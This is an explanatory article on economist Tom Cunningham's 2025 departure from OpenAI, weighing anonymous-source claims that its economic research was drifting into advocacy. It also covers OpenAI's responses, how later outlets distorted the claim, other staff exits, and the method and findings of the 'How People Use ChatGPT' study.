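# Tom Cunningham's departure from OpenAI and the company's economic research

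## Who Tom Cunningham is and what OpenAI's economists do

Tom Cunningham is an economist who worked at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, until September 2025. He was on its Economic Research team, which studies how people use AI and how AI affects work and the economy. In December 2025, WIRED, citing four anonymous sources, reported that Cunningham had left after concluding that it had become difficult to publish high-quality research there. He also reportedly saw a growing tension between rigorous analysis and advocacy for the company. OpenAI disputes this and says it has only expanded its economic research. Cunningham declined to comment to WIRED. He now works at METR, a nonprofit that measures the capabilities and risks of AI systems.

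### When he left

Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025, according to the opening of the WIRED article, which is available in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. The date is easy to get wrong because the news came out about three months later and other outlets repeated it before the end of the year. For example, eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) appeared on 15 December.

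On 3 February 2026 the Financial Times published an article on senior staff leaving OpenAI, which The Irish Times also ran as *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). It listed Cunningham with two people who had moved more recently. Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research, had left in January, and Andrea Vallone, who led research on how OpenAI's models should behave, had joined the rival company Anthropic the same month. Further down, the article dates Cunningham's exit to the previous year, but a reader who stops at the list would think all three left at about the same time.

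The Financial Times also attributed all three departures to a shift of resources from long-term research towards ChatGPT. That explanation fits Tworek better than Cunningham. People close to Tworek said OpenAI's leaders had rejected his requests for staff and computing power, while Cunningham's reported complaint was about publication. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected the newspaper's account, but he discussed how much the company invests in long-term research and did not address the economists.

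One source conflicts with the September date. *Tom Cunningham*, a profile on the third-party site The Org, lists him at OpenAI until November 2025 and at METR from October. But it also lists him as a data scientist for his whole time at OpenAI, omitting his move to the economics team, so it is a poor reason to reject WIRED's date. His own résumé gives only years, and puts both the end of the OpenAI job and the start of the METR job in 2025.

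### His career

Cunningham came to economics by way of philosophy and software. He took an honours degree in philosophy at the University of Otago in New Zealand, spent about six years as a programmer and manager at two companies, and then went to the London School of Economics, where he finished a doctorate in economics in 2012. Cunningham's résumé lists these posts from the end of the doctorate onwards:

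| Years | Employer | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 2011–2012 | Harvard University | College Fellow (postdoctoral) |
| 2012–2013 | Tel Aviv University | Postdoctoral researcher |
| 2013–2015 | Institute for International Economic Studies, Stockholm | Assistant professor |
| 2014–2015 | Caltech | Visiting associate |
| 2015–2020 | Facebook (now Meta) | Research scientist |
| 2021–2022 | Twitter | Senior staff data scientist |
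| 2023 | Integrity Institute | Resident fellow |
| 2023–2024 | OpenAI | Data science |
| 2024–2025 | OpenAI | Economic Research |
| 2025– | METR | Technical staff |

As an academic, Cunningham studied decision-making, particularly how to detect influences on a choice that the person choosing does not notice or admit. At Facebook and Twitter, he designed and interpreted experiments in which a platform shows a change to some users and withholds it from others. He and Dominic Coey published a method for getting more accurate estimates from such experiments. He also worked on content moderation, how advertisers behave when an auction changes, and network effects, meaning how one person's use of a platform changes its value to others.

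By the time he joined Economic Research, Cunningham had spent most of a decade inside large technology companies, so the ordinary restrictions on corporate research can hardly have surprised him. This makes it somewhat less likely that his reported complaint came from a professor's unfamiliarity with industry, though it doesn't show that the complaint was correct.

He says he began working on the economics of AI in mid-2024. He describes the work as writing assessments, analysing data, doing original research and dealing with academic economists, on both the short-run and long-run effects of AI. The only product of that work in his list of papers is *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), which he wrote with Aaron Chatterji, David Deming and four others. It is a working paper, meaning that it was circulated before a journal had put it through peer review. The assessments are not on the list and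 presumably stayed inside the company, as most corporate research does, so outsiders can judge only part of what he did there.

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a non-profit that assesses the abilities and safety of the most advanced AI, according to *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood* (Thompson, 2026). According to *Tom Cunningham*, his METR staff profile, Cunningham's work there includes "time horizon" metrics, which rate an AI system by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. He also builds models of recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps build a better one.

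### Why an AI company employs economists

Technology companies have long employed economists. Metz noted in *OpenAI Hires Former White House Official as Its Chief Economist* that Google and Facebook hired experienced ones early in their growth. Cunningham's work on advertising auctions is a fair example of what economists do at technology companies. Economists at an AI company have a much wider subject, because the product may change the labour market.

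OpenAI also has something that outside economists want. In October 2025, weeks after leaving, Cunningham published *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (2025), a draft post that sorts the evidence on AI's effects into five kinds:

- capabilities, meaning tests of what AI can do on tasks typical of the economy;
- uplift, the effect on the productivity of people who work with it;
- adoption, by occupation, industry and type of person;
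- usage, the tasks for which people actually turn to AI;
- economic effects, such as changes in hiring and wages by occupation.

University researchers can do much of this without a company's help. They can run a trial with programmers, survey households about adoption, or look for changes in employment, as Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford did in a 2025 paper that Cunningham cites. Usage is harder for them to study. Both of Cunningham's examples of usage research use company records, one of conversations with Anthropic's model Claude and the other of ChatGPT messages. Researchers can survey people about what they do with ChatGPT, but OpenAI holds the messages. If it decides not to analyze them, or not to release an analysis, nobody outside the company can simply do the same work.

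Usage data also have limits, as Pamela Mishkin, who led Economic Research for a time and left OpenAI in May 2026, told the Washington Post's Nitasha Tiku. At a summit in India in February 2026, policymakers came to Mishkin with questions, and she had to explain that a worker's conversations with ChatGPT give only part of the picture. They don't show whether an outsourced worker is about to lose the job to an AI agent, a program that carries out a task by itself. To learn that, she said, one would have to watch the employer redesign its workflow (Tiku 2026, *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*). More generally, displacement, meaning that workers lose jobs, hours or pay because AI does their tasks, can affect people who have never used ChatGPT.

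Much of the debate therefore relies on a more indirect measure, exposure, which is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. In the simplest version, researchers take a list of an occupation's tasks and judge whether AI could do or speed up each one. If it could for eight tasks out of twenty, the exposure is 40 per cent.

That figure is not a forecast of job loss, though it doesn't rule job loss out either. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) gives several reasons why an exposed occupation may survive: customers may want to deal with a person, an institution may need a person to be accountable, or lower costs may raise demand enough that the industry hires more people.

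OpenAI has a stake in what its usage data show. It had a valuation of $500 billion at the start of 2026 and, as The Irish Times noted, has to convince investors that it will earn the revenue to justify it. Evidence that AI saves workers time helps to sell the product, while evidence that it eliminates their jobs could bring regulation and public anger. Molly Kinder, a former Brookings Institution researcher who now runs an organisation concerned with AI and workers, told Tiku that lawmakers are reluctant to act without more data on jobs, which makes the data they do get more influential. In July 2026 Google released a report on AI usage that found AI was helping workers, not replacing them, and major news outlets repeated the conclusion in their headlines.

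Having a stake in the result does not prove that anyone distorts the findings. Jack Clark, who heads Anthropic's internal think tank, has argued that his company's research gives the world better data even when the findings are negative. People would also soon stop trusting good news from a company known for burying bad news. But OpenAI is accused of selective publication, which means releasing some findings more readily than others because of what they show. Even if every published paper were sound, the public could still get a lopsided picture.

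### The team before and after October 2024

OpenAI's researchers were studying jobs before the company had a chief economist. In 2023 Mishkin, with Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning and Daniel Rock, wrote *GPTs are GPTs*, an early study of how large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, might affect the labour market. Cunningham counts it among the prominent exposure indices, a line of work he starts with Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013).

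Mishkin's Economic Research team was then part of AGI Readiness, a larger group that studied more broadly what powerful AI would do to society. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that can match people across most kinds of work. Brundage, who headed the group, writes in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next* that he advised executives and the board on whether OpenAI was ready to manage such systems and whether the rest of the world was.

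On Tuesday 22 October 2024, OpenAI named Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji as its first chief economist. The next day, Miles Brundage announced that he was leaving, in part because the constraints on publishing had become too much for him. He also said that Economic Research, which had recently stopped being a sub-team of AGI Readiness, would move under Chatterji, and that the remaining members of AGI Readiness would go to other teams. Writing in Fortune, Meyer (2024) wondered in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* whether losing the economists had finally prompted Brundage to leave. Meyer was speculating, since Brundage's post does not give that reason and Brundage had not answered Fortune's questions when the article came out.

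Chatterji is a professor of business and public policy at Duke University who has published more than 30 peer-reviewed articles. He was previously chief economist of the Commerce Department and coordinated the $52 billion CHIPS and Science Act for the Biden White House. OpenAI (2024) announced that his work would cover growth and job creation, the effects of building AI infrastructure, longer-term labour market trends, and ways to help workers benefit from AI. The work was meant to inform policymakers and academics, help OpenAI serve its developers, and help businesses "grow and compete".

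That remit explicitly includes job creation but covers job loss only, if at all, as one of the "challenges" the research was to help people prepare for. A press release is weak evidence of what a team will study, and the company's wording had changed by December 2025, when OpenAI spokesperson Rob Friedlander included "disruptions" among the team's subjects in a statement quoted by eWeek. Still, the announcement made the commercial purpose clear. The economists had moved from a group that advised on whether the company was ready for its own technology to one whose research was also meant to be useful to its customers.

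In an interview with iCapital, Chatterji recalled that as he built up the team, he wanted a strong focus on the future of work. He also added a group on how businesses adopt AI, because he thought AI could not succeed without them. Another group took on the "AGI economy", the questions for which economists have no ready tools. In its job advertisement *Economist*, OpenAI seeks people up to five years past their doctorate to study labour markets, the behaviour of firms and the wider economy with "novel, large-scale datasets". One of the team's labour economists, Alex Martin Richmond, previously led research on labour market trends at the Burning Glass Institute. She speaks in OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026), a session on what usage data reveal about the labour market. OpenAI also brings in academics part-time as "economists in residence", who lead their own work and contribute to the team's.

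Cunningham was probably on the team under both arrangements. If he began working on the economics of AI in mid-2024, according to his résumé, he was there some months before Chatterji, his later co-author on the ChatGPT paper. He left about eleven months after the change. According to WIRED's sources, at least one other person left the team in the same period, also over what the sources saw as a new reluctance to publish unwelcome results. Mishkin, who had led the economists when they were still part of AGI Readiness, stayed at OpenAI until May 2026.

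## What is known about why he left

Cunningham has not publicly explained why he left OpenAI. Almost everything published about his reasons comes from one December 2025 WIRED article, which relied on anonymous sources and which other outlets then retold.

### What Cunningham has said himself

In September 2025, the month he left, Cunningham published a post called *Economics and Transformative AI*, in which he wrote, "I'll explain why I left OpenAI another time." He did say that he was going to METR because he wanted to work on measuring what AI systems can do.

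That sentence is the only first-hand evidence on the question. It predates the press coverage, so Cunningham can't have been echoing a journalist's account of his motives. He also treated leaving OpenAI as a separate matter from joining METR. This suggests the new job wasn't the whole explanation, since he had just announced it and still put off explaining why he left. But eight words are weak support for that conclusion, and people often delay explaining why they left a job, sometimes only because they are still on good terms with their colleagues.

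Cunningham has continued to write about AI and the economy, but more than a year later he does not appear to have publicly explained his exit. His résumé lists the OpenAI jobs without comment. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) has one line welcoming a "senior economist" who had most recently worked at OpenAI, and his METR staff page describes his research at OpenAI without saying why he stopped.

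Cunningham declined to comment for the WIRED article that attributed a serious complaint to him. His refusal is very weak evidence for or against that account. He had an easy chance to correct the story, but if he had signed a confidentiality agreement, it could have stopped him from either correcting or confirming it. Whether he signed one is not public.

### What WIRED's sources said

WIRED spoke to four people it did not name. Their most important claim was about a message that Cunningham shared inside OpenAI when he left. The closest text to WIRED's own wording is a sentence in techyes' *Former openai employees say they left because the company was too restrictive*, which copies another outlet's short post. According to that sentence, Cunningham saw a growing tension in the team's work between "conducting rigorous analysis" and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". WIRED attributed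 this to "sources familiar with the situation".

The phrase "de facto advocacy arm" may not be Cunningham's own wording. WIRED reported it in indirect speech, relying on sources who relayed what he had said. eWeek put the phrase in quotation marks and attributed it to Cunningham, which makes the wording look more certain than it is. The sources may well have remembered the phrase exactly, or had the message in front of them. But WIRED quoted another internal message directly, and that it did not do so here suggests that its reporters either had not seen the text or were not free to print it.

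The complaint is also fairly moderate. It describes a team under tension between two roles, which implies that the team was still doing both. Nothing in the sentence implies that OpenAI falsified a result or that the economists had given up serious work. Cunningham also doesn't seem to have disowned his work there. He keeps *How People Use ChatGPT* on his list of papers, and METR mentions it in his profile.

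That paper came out in the month he left, and it complicates the view that the team produced only publicity. In *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*, an article for Futurism, Landymore describes the September report on how people use ChatGPT, led by chief economist Aaron Chatterji, as one that might seem "suspiciously glowing", but does not mention that Cunningham co-wrote it. Cunningham may have disliked how the company promoted the findings, or he may have objected to other work that was never published. The public evidence is not enough to tell.

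WIRED's sources also accused OpenAI, more broadly, of growing more guarded about releasing work on the economic harms of AI, such as lost jobs, while continuing to publicise favourable results. An economist who had previously worked with the company told WIRED that it was increasingly publishing research that glorified its own technology. eWeek gives the example of a report that AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day. That report was recent when the WIRED article came out in December, so it may illustrate what the sources meant, but it probably doesn't help explain why Cunningham left in September.

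Several retellings mention "at least two" departures from the team, including Cunningham's. The other person remains unnamed. It was not Pamela Mishkin, the team's former leader, or Zoë Hitzig, one of Cunningham's co-authors on the ChatGPT paper, because both still worked at OpenAI when the article appeared.

Four sources are much better than one, and many people could have read and described a message that Cunningham shared internally. WIRED also knew who its sources were and could judge whether they were in a position to know. If all four had read the same message, their accounts are good evidence of what it contained but much weaker evidence that its complaint was fair. People who speak to a reporter about their employer without permission are also more likely than their colleagues to be unhappy with it. That doesn't make the sources wrong, but nobody outside WIRED can tell how many of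 them had seen a paper held back.

People who spoke under their own names offer some support, though it is less direct than it first appears. The WIRED article recalled Miles Brundage's exit in 2024. In a passage quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, he wrote that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its output from so many angles, that it was "hard for me to publish on all the topics" he cared about. This is a complaint about a slow and cautious review process, not a claim that the company blocked bad news. Brundage said in the same post that OpenAI remained an exciting place for many kinds of work.

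Fortune (2024) connected his exit with an earlier dispute in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, rebuked Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing a paper on AI safety that implicitly criticised the company. The dispute suggests that critical research could cause conflict among OpenAI's leaders well before Cunningham joined its economists. But Toner was a director and her paper concerned safety, so the dispute is weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat an employee's findings on jobs.

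### OpenAI's side

Shortly after Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, posted a message about the matter on the company's internal Slack. WIRED saw this message, so its wording is more certain than that of the parting message. Kwon wrote that his view on "hard subjects" was "not that we shouldn't talk about them". He argued that OpenAI is both a research institution and the leading company putting AI into the world, and so "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes". Landymore adds that Kwon wanted the company to "build solutions" as well as publish research.

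There is a sensible argument for Kwon's view that OpenAI's duty goes beyond describing a harm and that its work includes planning how to deal with it. A university economist who finds that AI is destroying a kind of job can publish the result and leave the response to others. If OpenAI did the same, people would reasonably ask why it was still selling the product.

If OpenAI had to have a plan for fixing a harm before publishing research on it, the harms that nobody there knows how to fix would stay private longest, and those may be the ones outsiders most need to hear about. Many of the possible remedies for job losses, such as unemployment insurance or taxes, belong to governments, which would struggle to prepare them if the company withheld the evidence until it had a remedy. In the lines WIRED quoted, Kwon did not say that OpenAI should hold research back until it had a solution. His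 message is compatible with publishing everything and adding proposals, or with publishing much less.

Kwon's message is decent evidence of a dispute inside OpenAI over how to handle hard subjects. It lends some support to WIRED's sources on that narrower point, but doesn't show who was right. According to eWeek, Kwon was responding to the concerns raised by Cunningham's departure, and an executive has little reason to assure staff that hard subjects are allowed unless some of them think otherwise.

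In OpenAI's public reply, spokesperson Rob Friedlander told WIRED that the company had widened the scope of its economic research since hiring Chatterji. He said the team carries out "rigorous analysis" to help the company, policymakers and the public understand how people use AI and how it is changing the economy, including benefits and possible disruptions.

eWeek summarises this as a denial that OpenAI suppresses research. The words it quotes are less direct than that. Friedlander described what the team does and how it had grown, but in those words he did not dispute the existence of the parting message or say that OpenAI releases unfavourable findings as readily as favourable ones. Both accounts could be accurate, because a team can take on more people and publish more papers while its employer becomes choosier about which ones come out. Growth is still relevant evidence. A company that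 simply wanted to avoid awkward findings about jobs could have let the team shrink after Brundage's group broke up, and it did the opposite.

Later reporting gives the general accusation more weight. On 30 April 2026 the New York Times published an essay by Jasmine Sun (excerpted in New Savanna's *The coming AI-driven workplace apocalypse [We aren't ready]* (2026)) on the fear within the AI industry that automation will take away ordinary people's economic leverage. Saunders relates in *AI Politics 13* that several people told Sun anonymously that Chris Lehane, the executive to whom Chatterji reportedly answers, had killed or sidelined five research projects, including one on long-run economic forecasting. Sun's sources also described a rule against releasing work on a problem until the company had a solution to it, which matches the stricter of the two readings of Kwon's memo.

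Lehane replied on the record that OpenAI wanted "applied physics, not theoretical physics". This defends a preference for practical research but does not dispute that the company had given some projects a lower priority. However, Saunders's account does not name Cunningham, and Sun's sources may overlap with WIRED's. Her essay makes it more believable that economists at OpenAI had grounds for complaint, but it can't show that any of these projects was the reason Cunningham left.

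### How the claim changed in retelling

Most people who heard about Cunningham's exit learned of it from a summary of WIRED's article, or a summary of a summary, rather than the original, and the accusation generally became harsher or broader in the retelling. DigiconAsia's *Economist’s real reason for resignation from big tech AI firm revealed* (2025) had appeared by 12 December, and Windows Central later published its own version. The podcast host Dana Whitaker worked from the Futurism article, so her listeners heard Futurism's paraphrase of WIRED's paraphrase of what the sources had said about the message.

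| Outlet | The claim as it appeared there | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| techyes | The team faced a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as a de facto advocacy arm | Nothing: this is the WIRED sentence |
| DigiconAsia | There were tensions between rigorous analysis and serving as an "informal promotional entity" for OpenAI's tools | Advocacy for the company became promotion of its products |
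| eWeek | The team faced tension between serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" | The sources' account became a direct quotation |
| Gizmodo | The team was pretty much functioning as OpenAI's advocacy arm | The tension disappeared |
| Landymore | The team was veering away from real research and acting like a propaganda arm | The tension disappeared and advocacy became propaganda |
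| Whitaker | The team was drifting from real research and starting to operate like a propaganda arm | As at Futurism, at one more remove |
| Windows Central | OpenAI's record on AI safety borders on that of a de facto advocacy arm | A complaint about the economists became a verdict on the company's safety work |

The most important difference is that the second version omits the word "tension". The original wording leaves room for an economist who might dispute a paper's framing and sometimes win. If the team is already an advocacy arm, as the second version says, nobody should trust what it publishes. A reader who knows only that version will dismiss the ChatGPT study and everything after it. The original supports a milder response, which is to judge the team's papers on their merits and wonder what is missing.

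"Propaganda" is a stronger charge than advocacy because it usually implies an intention to mislead. A company's advocate can be honest, using only true statements and leaving the other side to make its own case. This is close to the selective publication that WIRED's sources alleged. The WIRED sentence doesn't show that Cunningham used the word "propaganda", which appears to have entered the story at Futurism.

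Cunningham wrote to his colleagues and then declined to talk to the press. Headlines further distorted the story by presenting him as a public accuser. Futurism described him as quitting and "saying" that the company was hiding the truth, and eWeek described him as "accusing" it of silencing research. Whitaker read from a headline but qualified it, telling her listeners what would follow "if that's accurate".

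### The Financial Times and the turn to ChatGPT

The Financial Times article, carried by The Irish Times, based its account of the shift towards ChatGPT on ten current and former employees. Researchers at the company have to apply to senior executives for computing "credits". People close to the company said that researchers working on anything other than language models were often refused credits or given too few to test their ideas. Teams that built video and image generators also felt neglected.

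Jerry Tworek's case fits that explanation well. After seven years at OpenAI, he wanted to study how a model can keep learning from new data without losing what it already knows, but the company rejected his requests for staff and computing power. The disagreement reportedly ended in a stand-off with Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. Even here, resources were only part of the dispute, because Pachocki reportedly doubted Tworek's scientific approach and thought OpenAI's existing kind of model was more promising.

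Andrea Vallone's case fits this explanation less well, because her work concerned ChatGPT, the product OpenAI was supposedly favouring. Two people familiar with her exit said the company had given her an "impossible" mission, to protect the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. If they are right, her problem was the job itself. The article does not say that she lacked computing power. Vallone did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

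The Financial Times listed Cunningham among people who left "over the strategic shift", but he fits that description least of all. The only detail it gave about him was that he had suggested OpenAI was "straying from impartial research" towards work that promoted the company, which has nothing to do with resources. The article then credits WIRED with first reporting his departure. The Financial Times may have confirmed the point with its own sources, but the article does not say so, and it is safer to treat the two reports as one piece of evidence about Cunningham.

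The Financial Times reports that Altman declared a "code red" over the need to improve ChatGPT in December 2025, after Google had released a stronger model, but Cunningham had left about three months earlier. The newspaper's sources did describe earlier changes, including projects that OpenAI wound down over the previous year, so the shift may have been under way while he was there. Nobody in the article says that it affected the economists.

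OpenAI's focus on ChatGPT probably did not affect Cunningham the way it affected Tworek. Cunningham's best-known work at OpenAI is about ChatGPT, and a company staking its future on ChatGPT has good reason to pay for research into who uses it and why. Mark Chen, the research chief, says long-term research still takes up most of OpenAI's computing power and investment. If he is right, that would weaken the explanation for Tworek's exit but not the complaint attributed to Cunningham, because an economist can have all the computing power he needs and still be unable to publish.

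The two explanations could share a cause, since pressure to satisfy investors might make executives less patient both with research that doesn't improve the product and with research that makes it look bad. One person familiar with the company's research ambitions told the Financial Times that work outside the central teams "becomes increasingly political". Investor pressure is a reasonable guess about why both kinds of dispute arose in the same period, but no source has linked it to Cunningham's case.

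### Zoë Hitzig's resignation

Another author of the ChatGPT paper, Zoë Hitzig, resigned on Monday 9 February 2026, six days after the Financial Times article. She gave her reasons in a New York Times guest essay titled "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit". According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026), she had spent two years at the company, where she helped guide safety policies and shape how it built and priced its models.

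Hitzig left because OpenAI had recently introduced ads in ChatGPT. She accepted that ads are a legitimate way to pay for expensive models, but she did not trust the company with what users had told ChatGPT. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*, people have confided medical fears, relationship problems and religious beliefs to it. She argued that using that record to sell things would create a serious risk of manipulation. CNN (2026) quoted her on this risk in an article about a wave of AI researchers who were warning of dangers as they left their companies.

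Hitzig's stated reason for leaving OpenAI was a product decision that came months after Cunningham, her co-author on the company's main economics paper, had gone. The accounts of her essay do not mention any difficulty in publishing, so her exit does not support the conclusion that both left over the company's research. Both cases do involve a worry that commercial interests were pulling the company away from its earlier commitments. According to SiliconANGLE, Hitzig also said that OpenAI might no longer be interested in some of the larger problems that AI poses for society, which is at least close to the concern attributed to Cunningham.

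Readers can judge Hitzig's argument from her own words, but for Cunningham's they have to rely on what unnamed people told a magazine about a message that isn't public.

### Sorting the evidence

Few facts about the departure are documented. Cunningham left OpenAI in 2025 and joined METR, and he wrote in September that he would explain the departure later. OpenAI has said publicly that its economic research has expanded. Kwon's memo is almost as well documented, since WIRED saw it and printed part of it, but only those extracts are public. Hitzig's resignation and her reasons are also on record, but they are evidence about her decision rather than Cunningham's.

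All the specific information about Cunningham's motives comes from anonymous sources, including the contents of the parting message, the claim that he had found it hard to publish good work, and the account of the other economist's exit. The parting message is the most credible of these because several people could have read it, Kwon's memo makes sense as a reply to something like it, and OpenAI did not contest it in its quoted statement. The claim that the company had become reluctant to publish bad news is harder to assess, because it concerns the reasons for decisions that may have been made above the sources' level. Sun's reporting, which also relies mostly on unnamed people, makes that claim more plausible.

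The rest is inference, including the claim that he left because of the problems he complained about. WIRED's sources made that connection, and it is the most natural reading, but people often have a grievance and a better offer at the same time. Cunningham wanted to measure AI's abilities, and METR specialises in that. OpenAI was also his third employer since he left Facebook in 2020, so he might have moved on in 2025 even if his team had published everything he wrote. The Financial Times's explanation is even weaker, because it places him in a dispute over resources that no one has said he was part of.

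## How the ChatGPT usage study worked and what it found

*How People Use ChatGPT*, the paper Cunningham co-wrote at OpenAI, appeared on 15 September 2025. It describes how people used the consumer version of ChatGPT from its launch in November 2022 to mid-2025.

Most earlier evidence on how people use chatbots came from surveys, which depend on people describing their own habits accurately. Two research teams had analysed real chatbot conversations, but from services with far fewer users. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) drew on messages from the world's most popular chatbot.

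Six of the seven authors held positions at OpenAI. The seventh, David Deming, was an economist at Harvard, and Harvard's ethics board approved the study. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation, released it as a working paper. Chatterji and colleagues thank Jason Kwon, among other colleagues, for help and comments. Kwon was the strategy chief who soon afterwards wrote the Slack message about hard subjects. The authors offer their code on request. Outsiders could use it to check the analysis for mistakes, but they could not rerun the study without the ChatGPT messages.

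### Which messages the study covers

The economists randomly sampled messages that people sent on the Free, Plus and Pro plans between May 2024 and June 2025. They left out the Business, Enterprise and Education plans, as Orland noted in *What do people actually use ChatGPT for?* (2025). They also left out minors and anyone who used ChatGPT without logging in.

OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* describes a later dataset that uses the same classifiers. For that dataset, OpenAI also excluded deleted conversations, banned or deactivated accounts, and users who had opted out of having their messages used to train its models. If the original study followed the same rules, the last exclusion may matter most, because people who handle confidential documents at work have a good reason to opt out. The sample may therefore miss some professional use even on consumer plans.

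The researchers picked conversations at random and then took one message from each, so a forty-message session spent fixing a program had the same chance of supplying a message as a single question about a recipe. This gives less weight to uses that involve long conversations. OpenAI sampled messages directly for its later data, and it warns that some of the shares differ as a result.

D3, a research institute at Harvard, gives the study's size as 1.1 million conversations, while OpenAI's announcement gives it as 1.5 million. *What ChatGPT Users Want* says the researchers drew 1.58 million messages from more than 1.1 million conversations, which can't be quite right if they took only one message from each. Entrepreneur's *Here’s How People Are Actually Using ChatGPT, According to OpenAI* reports that the roughly 1.5 million messages came from 130,000 users.

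The best explanation is that there were two samples. One had about 1.1 million conversations, with one message taken from each. The other had about 1.58 million messages from 130,000 people, or roughly twelve per person. OpenAI's "1.5 million conversations" appears to be the number of messages in the second sample, mislabeled as conversations.

### How a language model labelled the messages

The researchers worked only with labels assigned by a language model and did not read the messages themselves. An internal tool first removed names and other personal details from the text and separated it from the user's account. The model then chose a label for each message from a fixed list, using up to ten earlier messages from the same conversation as context.

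They ran five of these classifiers, each with its own written instructions. The classifiers recorded:

- whether the message was part of paid work;
- its topic, from 24 categories that the researchers then combined into seven;
- whether the user was asking for information, getting ChatGPT to do something, or expressing a feeling or view;
- which of 333 work activities it matched, nearly all of them from O\*NET, the US government's database of what people do in their jobs;
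- how satisfied the user seemed with the exchange.

For the first classifier, a model follows short instructions to judge whether the user's last message seems likely to be part of a job. The instructions include a request to rewrite a complaint to human resources as an example of a work message, and "Does ice reduce pimples?" as an example of a non-work message. The model has no information about the user's occupation, so if a nurse asked about pimples on behalf of a patient, it would probably classify the message as personal.

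Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a critique of the method, praises the researchers for publishing these instructions, which companies rarely do. Its writer tried them on an invented conversation that was about work except for a casual remark at the end, and the model labelled it as non-work. One example can't show how often this happens. If work conversations end with casual remarks about equally often each year, the mistake makes the work share too low every year but has little effect on the trend.

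The critique also objects to the categories themselves. Its writer asked how to make an email look more professional, and the model labelled the request "asking", though the writer wanted a better email, which would make it "doing". The distinction between these two categories is important to the paper's main conclusion.

### Checking the labels against human judgement

The researchers could not read their own data, so they tested the classifiers on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users of another chatbot service had agreed to share. They compared the model's labels for a sample of these conversations with labels assigned by people.

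The sample was small, at 149 conversations, and the people often disagreed with each other. Researchers usually measure this kind of agreement with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the labellers agreed no more often than they would by chance. For example, if two people chose the same topic 60 per cent of the time, and chance would have produced 26 per cent agreement, kappa would be 0.34 divided by 0.74, or about 0.46. Thoughtful Technologist reports the same figure for topics, which statisticians usually call moderate agreement. Kappa for the quality of the interaction was only 0.13.

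With this much disagreement, there is often no settled right answer for a model to match. The broad topic shares can still be roughly right, since many errors cancel out over a million messages, but a difference of one or two percentage points between topics means little. The model's satisfaction scores are much less reliable, because people could hardly agree on whether a user was satisfied.

WildChat's users also differ from ChatGPT's. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) puts the work-related share of Australian WildChat conversations at 61.1 per cent, compared with 37.3 per cent in OpenAI's worldwide data. Some of that gap may be due to Australia or to differences in method, but it suggests that the researchers tested their classifiers on conversations that were much more often about work than the ones they wanted to describe. Classifiers that label office emails reliably may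 be less accurate on questions about homework or health.

### Linking messages to jobs and education

The researchers needed to know users' occupations to compare how, for example, lawyers and shop assistants use ChatGPT, but OpenAI's message records do not contain this information. An outside vendor held the employment and education data in a "clean room", a secure system that lets researchers combine two datasets without seeing the individual records in either. According to Harvard D3, the team could run only pre-approved queries that returned totals.

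*How People Use ChatGPT* gives no results for any group of fewer than 100 users. This protects people in rare jobs from being identified, but it also means the study can't describe how they use ChatGPT. The study sorts occupations into broad groups such as "management and business", so it has no separate results for translators or paralegals, whose work is close to what a chatbot does.

### How many people used it, and how much of it was work

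By July 2025, 700 million people were using ChatGPT each week, which Chatterji and colleagues put at around 10 per cent of the world's adults. Users sent 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. These figures are now well out of date, as OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users.

The study's best-known result is that use outside work grew faster than use for work. eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document* (2025) reproduces the paper's table of daily messages, in which each figure is an average over a week in late June:

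| | June 2024 | June 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work messages per day | 213 million (47%) | 716 million (27%) | 3.4 times |
| Non-work messages per day | 238 million (53%) | 1,911 million (73%) | 8.0 times |
| All messages per day | 451 million | 2,627 million | 5.8 times |

The share of ChatGPT messages that were for work fell from 47 to 27 per cent, although the number of work messages more than tripled, rising by 503 million a day. The share fell because non-work messages rose by 1,673 million a day over the same period, making up about 77 per cent of the total increase.

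New users explain only part of the shift towards personal use. People who signed up later send a somewhat larger share of personal messages, but *How people use ChatGPT, for work and not* (2025), an economist's review of the paper, describes the differences between earlier and later users as relatively small. Long-standing users also moved towards personal use, while sending more messages overall.

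The share of consumer ChatGPT use that is for work depends on how researchers count it. It was 27 per cent for June 2025 and 37.3 per cent in OpenAI's later data. The difference may be partly because the later method gives long conversations more weight. Most consumer use is personal in both cases.

### What people used it for

Three topics made up nearly 80 per cent of messages. Practical guidance, which includes tutoring, how-to advice and help with ideas, accounted for 29 per cent. Tutoring and teaching alone made up about a tenth of all messages. Writing and seeking information accounted for 24 per cent each. A year earlier, writing had accounted for 36 per cent and seeking information for 14 per cent.

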